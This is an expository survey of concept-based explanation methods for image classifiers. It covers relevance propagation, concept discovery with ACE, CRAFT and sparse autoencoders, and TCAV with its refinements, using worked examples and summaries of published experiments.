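Suppose the score for "dog" is 10, and LRP assigns 6 of this to a channel for fur and 4 to a channel for eyes. The fur channel received an input of 1 from the dog's head and 2 from its body, so 2 of its relevance goes to the head and 4 to the body. The eye channel received input only from the head, so all 4 of its relevance goes there.

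| | Head | Body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap for fur | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Heatmap for eyes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The ordinary heatmap is the sum of the other two. It correctly shows that the head mattered most, but a reader might conclude that the network relied mainly on the eyes, even though fur contributed more.

### Choosing examples by relevance

A channel is identified only by a number, so an analyst has to find out what it stands for. The traditional way is to look at the images that activate the channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel had the highest relevance, and use its heatmap to mask everything outside the regions it highlights.

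To see the difference, suppose a channel in the last layer before the output responds to thin white strokes. Its relevance is then its activity multiplied by its weight for the predicted class.

| Image | Activity | Weight for the predicted class | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White fence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Spider's web | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Safe with a white watermark | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Ranking by relevance puts the safe first, whereas ranking by activity puts the fence first, even though the channel contributed nothing to that prediction. In this layer the channel's weight is constant for a given class, so the two rankings can differ only when the images belong to different classes. In earlier layers they can differ even within a class, because a channel's effect also depends on how the rest of the network uses its activity.

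Achtibat and colleagues found that VGG-16's heatmap for a picture of a safe highlighted a watermark across the middle. The images that most activated the channels involved suggested that these channels detected white strokes. The images chosen by relevance showed that the network mostly used them to detect white strokes in written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels one after another changed the network's confidence, but the network did not need the watermark to recognise the safe.

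They then started from one of these channels and looked for classes in which it was highly relevant. Images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, many of them hard to see. The network also used the channel to detect a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs, which are legitimate evidence. Deleting the channel to remove the watermark cue could therefore make the network worse at recognizing other classes.

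### Concept atlases and similar channels

A concept atlas combines the heatmaps for separate channels into one picture. The analyst divides the image into small regions, adds up each channel's relevance in each region, and labels the region with the channel that has the highest total. For the northern flicker, channels that the researchers named "red spot" and "black eyes" were the most relevant on the head, and two channels for dots were the most relevant on most of the upper body. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction overall. The atlas also showed that the network had used a thin red stripe in the tail feathers, where "red spot" was the second most relevant channel.

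The same calculation can trace a concept back to simpler ones. In a photograph of a bird called a bee-eater, one channel appeared to respond to an animal on a branch. Its relevance came from earlier-layer channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces and colourful feathers.

Achtibat and colleagues also looked for channels that might duplicate each other. They compared pairs of channels by how similarly they responded to the images that best represented each one, and found a cluster that responded to buttons, keys and small tiles. Four of these channels differed in their relevance to the model's predictions, so merging them into a single "button" concept would have been a mistake, though an understandable one. In a picture of a remote control, two channels for round buttons counted in favour of the label, while one for the layout of a computer keyboard counted against it. In a picture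 of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little influence on either label but was highly relevant for typewriters.

To test whether such explanations help non-experts, the researchers trained one classifier to rely on a black border around images and another not to. They recruited 25 people online for each of five explanation methods and asked them whether the border had affected the predictions. The table includes Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heatmap by weighting the channels of a late layer by their gradients.

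| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident, at about 77%. Those who saw CRP were almost as confident but rated their explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in. The participants knew they were looking for a border, so the study shows only that CRP helps people check a suspicion.

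### Discovering concepts from image segments

CRP treats each channel as one concept. Other methods search for concepts that may be spread over many neurons, without needing a predefined list. Ghorbani and colleagues developed one of the first, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE).

ACE takes a trained classifier and about 50 images of one class. It cuts each image up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so the segments range from patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges each segment to full image size, runs it through the classifier and records the activity in a late layer. A clustering algorithm then groups segments with similar activity. ACE discards segments far from the centre of their group and treats each group that remains as a concept.

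ACE scores importance with TCAV, the method that Adebayo and colleagues tested on hospital tags. A concept's score is the proportion of the class's images for which moving the network's activity slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. Only the direction of the change counts, so a concept that would raise the class score by a tiny amount on every image gets a perfect score.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. For police vans, the lettering was important and the asphalt was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

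Two experiments supported the importance scores. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. The researchers also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, so it evidently relied on details such as a zebra's stripes and didn't need the animal's overall shape.

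ACE is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) introduces a faster way to calculate concept directions, tests it by running ACE on the same type of network, and concludes that it is suitable for discovering concepts.

### Splitting activity into parts

Each segment in ACE can belong to only one concept, even if it shows two. ACE also fills the space around a segment with a uniform colour, which can affect the network's response. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, addressed both problems. Their method takes all the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cuts ordinary rectangular crops from them. It records the network's activity for each crop as a row of a matrix $A$, then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

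$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^\top \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, written as a pattern of activity over the network's neurons. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. No amount can be negative, so the method describes a crop only by what it contains. Suppose the pattern for a saw blade is (2, 1, 0) and the pattern for a tree trunk is (0, 1, 3). A crop with the activity (2, 2, 3) contains one unit of each, whereas ACE would have to assign the crop to just one of them.

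To explain a new image, the analyst keeps $W$ fixed and calculates the amounts of each concept that best reproduce the image's activity. If a concept is hard to understand, the analyst can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer. This can separate concepts that the network has merged by the later layer.

CRAFT scores importance by varying the amounts of the concepts and measuring how the output $Y$ changes. The score, called a total Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that remains on average when every concept except $i$ is held fixed:

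$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid U_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $U_{\sim i}$ stands for the amounts of all the other concepts. In the product model $x_1x_2$, with each input +1 or −1, both inputs have an index of 1, because changing either one always changes the output. A score based on the direction of the effect, as in TCAV, would be one half for both. Fel and colleagues also point out that gradients become noisier further from the output, which makes TCAV less reliable in early layers.

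In one CRAFT example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap did not explain why. CRAFT attributed the decision mainly to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers. Pictures of shovels often show dirt, and often people in winter clothes clearing snow. The network had apparently treated the astronaut's suit as ski trousers.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT describes one class with a small number of concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead builds a large vocabulary for all classes together. It is a small network trained on the internal activity of the network under study. It takes a list of activity values $h$ and turns it into a much longer list $z$, then tries to reconstruct $h$ from $z$:

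$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(h - b)\bigr), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b'$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ and $b'$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity in $z$:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The penalty leaves only a few entries of $z$ active for any input. Ideally, each entry, or learned unit, then responds to one recognisable thing. The unit's column in $W_d$ is the corresponding direction in the original network's activity. Training doesn't measure how much each unit matters for a prediction, so this must be calculated separately. The analyst can attribute a class score to the units with a method such as integrated gradients, then add up each unit's scores over all positions in the image.

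*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on 500 million image patches for each layer of a vision transformer. Because a transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, a unit can be most active at a patch unrelated to what activated it. One unit was most active at a patch of background but had been activated by spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, so an analyst who looked only at the most active patches would have been misled.

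Kim and colleagues therefore calculate an attribution for the unit's own activity instead of for the class score. The result, which they call an instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), shows which pixels activated the unit in a particular image. The most active patches for another unit seemed arbitrary, but its iERFs highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. To test the method, they put patches back onto a blank image in order of attribution, which generally restored a unit's activity faster than adding the most active patches first.

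### Linking single images, concepts and layers

The iERF also connects three types of explanation that researchers usually produce with separate tools. For a single prediction in a convolutional network, Kim and colleagues calculate how much each position in one layer contributed to a position in the next. If $v_j$ is the activity at position $j$ and $\hat v_{i \to j}$ is the part of it that came from position $i$, the share is

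$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat v_{i \to j},\, v_j \rangle}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

For example, if $v_j = (3, 4)$ and two positions contributed (3, 0) and (0, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25. Repeating this calculation down to the pixels gives the iERF of each position, and a weighted sum of the last layer's iERFs gives a heatmap for the whole prediction. Collecting activity from many images yields concepts for each layer, and iERFs illustrate them.

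The framework then links concepts in different layers by attributing the strength of a later concept to the earlier ones, which produces a graph of how the network builds up a prediction. The researchers tried several attribution methods for these links, and integrated gradients worked best. They compared the methods by removing the earlier concepts in order of importance and measuring how quickly the later concept faded.

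In one graph, a concept for red in an early layer contributed to a concept for a bird's chest in a later layer, and then to the label "house finch", although most of the picture was grey. Another graph explained why a network labelled a picture of a tiger cat "boxer", a breed of dog. One chain of concepts led from the lower half of the image to "tiger cat", while a competing chain led from dog-like features in the upper half to "boxer". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the graphs explain a mistake.

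Kim and colleagues did not use sparse autoencoders for the graphs. In six of the eight layers they compared in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the autoencoder's reconstruction error was larger than the activity itself, so replacing the activity with zeros would have been more accurate. Ordinary clustering had an error of between 0.37 and 0.69 times the size of the activity in those layers. The autoencoders did better in the last two layers. A set of recognisable units can therefore be a poor description of what the network computes, so it is worth checking the reconstruction error before using one.

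### Active features and selected features

The distinction between activity and relevance also matters when an analyst counts how often a model uses a feature. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in the layer just before the output of four image classifiers. In that layer, each feature's contribution to a class score is exactly its activity multiplied by a weight. For each image, VisionLogic ranks the features by their contribution to the predicted class and selects them in that order until they are enough to reproduce the prediction. A feature counts as active if its activity reaches the level seen in the training images of that class in which the feature was selected.

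Features that were active in many images were often selected in only a few. For one class in a vision transformer, a feature was active in 78.1% of images but selected in 10.0%. For a class in another network, ConvNeXt, the figures were 93.0% and 9.3%. The table gives the median number of features per image.

| Network | Active | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 7 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 1 |
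| ConvNeXt | 9 | 4 |
| Swin | 15 | 7 |

Common features are not necessarily important in these explanations. But a feature that VisionLogic does not select may still influence the output. Suppose snow adds 5 to the score for "wolf" and fur adds 4.9. If snow alone is enough for "wolf" to win, the procedure stops before it reaches fur, which contributes almost as much. The selected features are sufficient for the prediction, given the rule for ordering them, but they are not a complete list of what the network used.

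To find out what a selected feature responds to, VisionLogic uses heatmaps to choose which regions of an image to test. It then blurs a region and accepts it only if the blur switches the feature off. This is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than a heatmap alone. Geng and colleagues note that the blur itself may cause some of the change, because the network may not have seen images like that in training.

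A study with 465 participants also compared VisionLogic with ACE and CRAFT. Participants studied images with explanations and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new images without explanations. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who had seen no explanations.

| Task | Gradient heatmaps | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
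| Otter or beaver | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT on the first two tasks. None of the methods helped with the foxes. The result for CRAFT is surprising because Fel and colleagues had reported that it significantly improved people's predictions in two of three scenarios of the same benchmark. Geng and colleagues used adapted datasets, though, so they did not repeat the benchmark exactly. In both studies the researchers' own method did best, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be more convincing.

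### From single images to a whole class

Concept scores for one image form a list of numbers, and the lists for a whole class can reveal its typical strategies. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, do this with prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX. For each training image of a class, they calculate the relevance of every channel in a layer and collect the values in a vector $\nu$. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the vectors as a few overlapping clouds:

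$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu_i$, a shape $\Sigma_i$ and a share $\lambda_i$ of the images. The centre is a prototype, a typical way of using concepts to reach the label. For a new image, $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. Suppose the prototype for "flamingo" has relevance scores of 40 for feathers, 35 for red and 10 for water. An image with scores of 38, 15 and 30 differs from it by −2, −20 and +20, so the network relied much less than usual on red and much more on water. If $p(\nu)$ is very low, the image fits none of the typical strategies.

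This lets an analyst study both typical and unusual predictions. For the ImageNet class "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was the Chinese watermark that Anders and colleagues had found with SpRAy. The images furthest from the prototype included a group of cats sitting in cartons, and the network had used the cats as evidence for "carton". Other prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". A blurred picture from another dataset closely matched the prototype for "Windsor tie", because many training images of ties were low-resolution and the network had learned to treat blur as evidence for the class.

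The researchers compared prototypes built from relevance with ones built from average activity. In one test, they fitted one prototype to each of eight related classes, such as cats and their relatives, and assigned new images to the nearest prototype. For VGG-16, this put 56.4% of images in the right class with relevance prototypes and 24.8% with activity prototypes. Relevance prototypes were also better for spotting images from other classes. But activity prototypes changed less when fitted to different parts of the data, perhaps because they captured less of what distinguishes one class from another.

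Concept explanation clusters apply a similar idea to tables and text. *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposed grouping cases by both their local explanations and their input data. The full method, in *Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden, 2026), describes each group by an understandable combination of features and finds both frequent and rare patterns. *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (Haedecke, 2026) reports groups of texts about a particular product, with smaller groups for different aspects of it. Groups of outliers and misclassified cases pointed to weaknesses in the models. Including the input data gives each group more context, but the model may ignore some of that data, so an analyst should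 check that the groups differ in their attributions as well as their inputs.

### Evidence outside the object

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds. Ordinary heatmaps often just resemble the box, which adds little. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, adapted CRP to detectors and measured how much of a concept's evidence came from outside the box. For a concept with positive relevance $R_p^+$ at pixel $p$, the context score over $n$ images is

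$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p \notin B_j} R_p^+(x_j)}{\sum_{p} R_p^+(x_j)}$$

where $B_j$ is the box in image $x_j$. A score of 0 means that all the evidence was on the object, and a score of 1 means that it was all in the background. Activity would be a poor substitute for relevance here. A channel for a giraffe's spots is active on every giraffe in a picture, so most of its activity lies outside the box around any one of them.

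The scores showed that the detector YOLOv6 used concepts for dogs when it detected frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. But switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by only about 6% on average in images with a dog, and had no significant effect in images without one.

Switching off channels for people reduced the model's surfboard score more than switching off channels for surfboards reduced its person score. This matches the training data, where 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. The same concept could be background for one class and part of the object for another. For example, a channel for the texture of waves responded to the water around boats, but also to birds' feathers and blankets on beds. An analyst therefore needs a separate context score for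 each class.

### Ambiguous units, unstable concepts and doubtful names

The wave channel is an example of a unit that responds to several things. Geng and colleagues found a feature that responded to both fox ears and church tops, probably because both are triangular. They also found a second feature for fox ears, so features and concepts do not match one to one. One ConvNeXt feature was selected for at least 1% of the training images in 534 of the 1,000 classes. A name based on a few of those classes could easily be wrong for the rest. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, but their penalty only encourages few units to be active, which does not guarantee that each unit has a single meaning.

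Discovered concepts can also change when an analyst repeats the analysis. In factorisation, this can happen because different sets of concepts can fit the same data equally well. Suppose two crops have the activities (2, 1) and (1, 2). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, with amounts of 2 and 1 for the first crop and 1 and 2 for the second. The concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) also reproduce them exactly, with one concept per crop, so the result may depend on where the algorithm started. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In PCX, asking for more prototypes makes the description more detailed but less stable. An analyst can repeat the analysis with different starting points and parts of the data, and trust mainly the concepts that keep appearing. Even stable concepts may not be correct, since the prototypes from activity were stable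 but uninformative.

Naming the concepts is the least certain part of the process. The algorithms produce segments, directions or numbered units, and a person or another program names them. Ghorbani and colleagues found that people could pick out the segment that did not belong to a group 99% of the time, so the groups were visually consistent. But when they asked 30 people to describe groups of segments in one word, on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

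These names would lead to different predictions about the model. A "person" concept should still be present when someone turns their back to the camera, but a "face" concept should not. The unit activated by spilled pills is also hard to name. Kim and colleagues called it "Despair", which fits the images they display, but a unit that responded to pills and a few other objects common in sad pictures could produce the same examples. To choose between the names, an analyst would need images that separate them, such as pills in a cheerful advertisement and a despairing person without pills.

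## Testing a concept the user chooses

An analyst can also start with a named concept and test whether a model uses it. To find out whether a classifier recognises zebras by their stripes, the analyst can collect pictures of stripes, find the direction that represents them inside the network, and measure whether moving in that direction raises the score for "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for this, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The concept doesn't have to be one of the model's labels or appear in its training data, and the model needs no retraining.

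### From example pictures to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activity. The classifier learns one weight per neuron, and together the weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the sets. Scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept examples, this vector is the CAV.
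4. For each image of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activity moves in the direction of the CAV.
5. Report the share of images for which it rises.

Let $f_l(x)$ be the activity that image $x$ causes in layer $l$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns this activity into the score for class $k$. For a CAV $v$, step 4 calculates the directional derivative

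$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k\bigl(f_l(x) + \epsilon v\bigr) - h_k\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

and step 5 gives the TCAV score over the set $X_k$ of images with label $k$:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\bigl|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}\bigr|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1) for one photograph, the derivative along the CAV is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −1), the derivative is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. One of the two derivatives is positive, so the TCAV score for these photographs is 0.5.

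A user can also replace the random photographs with examples of related concepts. A CAV that separates stripes from dots and meshes represents what is particular to stripes rather than patterned surfaces in general.

### Why a score of 0.75 may mean nothing

If 150 of 200 zebra images have a positive derivative for "stripes", the TCAV score is 0.75. All 200 derivatives depend on the same CAV, and the gradients for different zebras are often similar. The score is therefore weaker evidence than 150 heads in 200 independent coin tosses, which would be seven standard deviations above the expected 100. In the last layer before a linear output, the gradients are identical, so every CAV gets a score of either 0 or 1. This includes meaningless CAVs, since a linear classifier returns a direction even when both sets of photographs are random.

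The user therefore has to repeat the procedure with new random photographs and compare the results with CAVs trained on random examples alone. Here are two invented outcomes that both begin with a score of 0.75:

| | "Stripes" in five runs | Random CAVs in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0.75, 0.72, 0.78, 0.74, 0.76 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.55, 0.49, 0.52 |
| Second outcome | 0.75, 0.20, 0.90, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.85, 0.40, 0.95, 0.45 |

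In the first outcome, stripes consistently score higher than random directions. In the second, both rows average 0.56, and the original 0.75 was luck.

Kim and colleagues typically did 500 runs and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out that the published TCAV code instead compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which also accounts for how much random scores vary. In one layer of an image classifier, the test correctly rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

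A small effect can pass the test. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.53 would be more than six standard errors from 0.5. The runs also use the same concept photographs, so a bias in those photographs affects every run.

### What the first tests found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogleNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers in wide use at the time. As expected, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. Other results revealed biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

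They also sorted images by similarity to a CAV to see what it had captured. The pictures of stripes closest to a "CEO" concept were pinstripes, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits. Sorting is an easy way to notice that a CAV represents something other than the concept it is named after.

To test TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each. In one dataset the word always matched the picture. In the others, they replaced it with a random word in some or all of the images. They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, which should be poor if the network had learned to rely on the words. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in each. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable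 captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher.

Fifty people recruited online then looked at heatmaps from two of these networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered. The heatmaps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. No group was asked to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment shows that people misread the heatmaps, but not that they would have done better with TCAV.

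The last test used a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2 also scored fairly high. This fitted the model's known error of often grading mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight for grade 1.

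### Counting signs and ignoring sizes

TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, so it gives a perfect score to tiny but consistent effects. Counting only signs also makes the score unstable for a concept with no effect, because the true derivative is zero and the sign of the estimate depends on small errors in the CAV.

More examples don't solve this, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain. The variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so the estimated derivative gets closer and closer to zero. But it's still equally likely to be just above or just below zero, and TCAV counts the first as 1 and the second as 0. Their remedy is to replace this count with a smooth curve:

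$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \Phi\bigl(\alpha\, S(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 0 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. With $\alpha = 10$, a derivative of 0.01 counts as 0.54 and a derivative of 0.3 counts as 0.999.

The older remedy is to divide the examples into batches, train a CAV on each and average the scores. For a neutral concept and a single image, the formulas in *α-TCAV* give these variances:

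| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.25 |
| Average over five batches | 0.05 |
| Smooth score with the same mean as five batches | 0.032 |
| Smooth score set to give a probability | 0.083 |

With the setting in the last row, the score is the probability that the concept's true effect is positive, if the errors are normally distributed and the user has no prior expectation. For a neutral concept, the score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the user collects. The user therefore still has to look at the size of an effect to tell whether it is negligible.

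In tests on bird photographs with 40 to 400 examples per CAV, ordinary TCAV varied the most. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so its main benefit is showing how much to trust each score.

Schrouff and colleagues found that an irrelevant concept can get a significant TCAV score even when it is compared with random CAVs. They trained a network to tell whether a bar was horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green at random, and the network was 100% accurate on test images without relying on colour. Yet the TCAV scores for colour were significant in two of the three layers. Colour had smaller effects than orientation, but TCAV uses only the sign of each effect, not its size.

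Their solution combines TCAV with integrated gradients. Let $a$ be the layer's activity for an image and $a'$ its activity for a baseline. The integrated conceptual sensitivity, or ICS, is

$$\mathrm{ICS}(x) = \bigl[(a - a') \cdot v\bigr] \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\bigl(a' + t(a - a')\bigr) \cdot v \; dt$$

The first factor is how much more of the concept the image contains than the baseline does. The integral is the concept's average effect on the output, per unit, along the path from the baseline to the image. If an image contains 2 more units of "stripes" than the baseline and each unit raises the output by 0.3 on average, the ICS is 0.6. Averaging the ICS over the images in a class gives a global score that reflects the size of the concept's effects.

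The ICS also depends on the baseline. One option is to subtract $\lambda$ units of the concept from the image's own activity, giving $a' = a - \lambda v$. The ICS then equals $h_k(a) - h_k(a')$, the resulting change in output. With other baselines, the scores for different concepts may not add up to the change in output.

In the bar experiment, the ICS for colour was close to zero, while the ICS for orientation was about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal bars. The second test used photographs of objects pasted onto unrelated scenes, with one network trained to name the object and another to name the scene. Object concepts should matter only to the first network, and scene concepts only to the second. Ordinary TCAV scores for irrelevant concepts were typically 0 or 1, and could flip between the two when the researchers retrained the CAV. The average ICS stayed near zero for irrelevant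 concepts and was positive for relevant ones.

ICS needs enough examples, because a small set of pictures can be separated in many different directions in a layer with many neurons. In the bar experiment, cutting the number of examples per neuron from 30 to 0.1 shrank the difference in score between relevant and irrelevant concepts from 45% to 15%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples helped in most layers of the larger networks.

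The two scores can lead to different conclusions. For the class "basketball", the ball, hoop, floor and jersey each had a TCAV score of 1, while race had 0.91 and gender 0.85. Average ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and the results for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

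### Using a named concept to explain one image

ICS also gives a local explanation for each image, using the same concepts as the global one. Schrouff and colleagues show three photographs of zebras at different distances. The concept "horse" mattered more in the distant one, and "striped" mattered more in the close-ups.

In a test of whether this helps people, 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra".

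| Explanations shown | Accuracy | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 0.35 |
| Global concept scores | 65% | 0.28 |
| Global scores and ICS for each image | 82% | 0.60 |

The global scores didn't help, perhaps because many of the images were unusual cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. The local scores did help, but participants could have inferred the prediction from the size of the scores without understanding how the network reached it, because ICS depends on the network's output for the same image. For the zebra–donkey cross, which the network did not label "zebra", every score was zero. When the network was wrong, participants' accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. A better test would hide the explanations while participants make their predictions, as the VisionLogic study did.

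ICS gives one number for the whole image. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) combines a concept vector with LRP to show where in the image the evidence for a concept is. The method, global-to-local concept attribution, runs LRP backwards from a detected object to the chosen layer, projects the relevance there onto the concept vector, and continues back to the pixels. It resembles CRP, but the user supplies a named direction that may involve many channels, instead of selecting one channel and naming it afterwards. The projection discards relevance unrelated to the concept, so the pixel scores no longer add up to the output.

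The researchers applied the method to two object detectors. For some detections of a person, the heatmaps for "surfboard", "skis" and "stop sign" had clear positive scores on those objects. This suggests that the detector uses the objects as evidence for a person, but doesn't establish it, because the examples were selected and the researchers did not test the detector with the objects removed.

The heatmaps also help check the concept vector itself. Images in which "wheel" accounted for a similar share of the relevance tended to show wheels of similar size, on similar vehicles, from similar angles. The vector seemed to represent particular views of wheels more than wheels in general.

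### Finding a better direction

A linear classifier is trained to find the weights that best separate the examples, and these may not point along the concept. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes and bright light, and a second responds only to bright light. Their activity is $(t + d,\ d)$, where $t$ is 1 for striped images and 0 for others, and $d$ is the brightness. Stripes change only the first neuron, so their true direction is (1, 0). But subtracting the second neuron from the first detects stripes best, because it cancels the brightness, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1).

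Now suppose the class score is the first neuron plus twice the second. Adding stripes raises the class score by 1, but the derivative along the classifier's direction is 1 − 2 = −1 (or −0.71 after scaling the CAV to length 1). This derivative is negative on every image, so the TCAV score is 0 even though adding stripes always raises the class score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, avoid this with pattern CAVs. For a concept that is either present or absent, a pattern CAV is simply the average activity for images with the concept minus the average for images without it:

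$$v \propto \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

If both sets in the example are equally bright on average, this gives (1, 0). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the two as a decoding direction, used to read a concept out of the activity, and an encoding direction, along which the concept changes the activity. TCAV needs the encoding direction.

Pahde and colleagues measured the difference by adding timestamps to photographs of skin and extra brightness to X-rays of hands, then comparing the network's activity for each image with and without the addition. Pattern CAVs were closer to the true change in every convolutional layer of VGG-16, but classifier CAVs were better at detecting whether the concept was present. In a third dataset, each of ten classes of cartoon birds was defined by one body part, so a network had to use that part. For two of three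 networks, pattern CAVs gave the most extreme TCAV score possible, while classifier CAVs understated how much the network relied on the part. For the third network, all the methods did equally well.

Motzkus and colleagues found that pattern CAVs varied less between layers but often highlighted a concept's surroundings. Vectors trained with masks marking the concept's position usually located it better, though not for "plant".

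### Concepts that occur together

Pattern CAVs also fail if the striped photographs are brighter on average. If the difference in brightness is 1 in the example above, the pattern CAV points along (2, 1) and mixes brightness with stripes. The bird experiments in *α-TCAV* had this problem. Some attributes are more common in certain species, and balancing the species changed many of the scores considerably. Smoothing the score could not correct for the imbalance.

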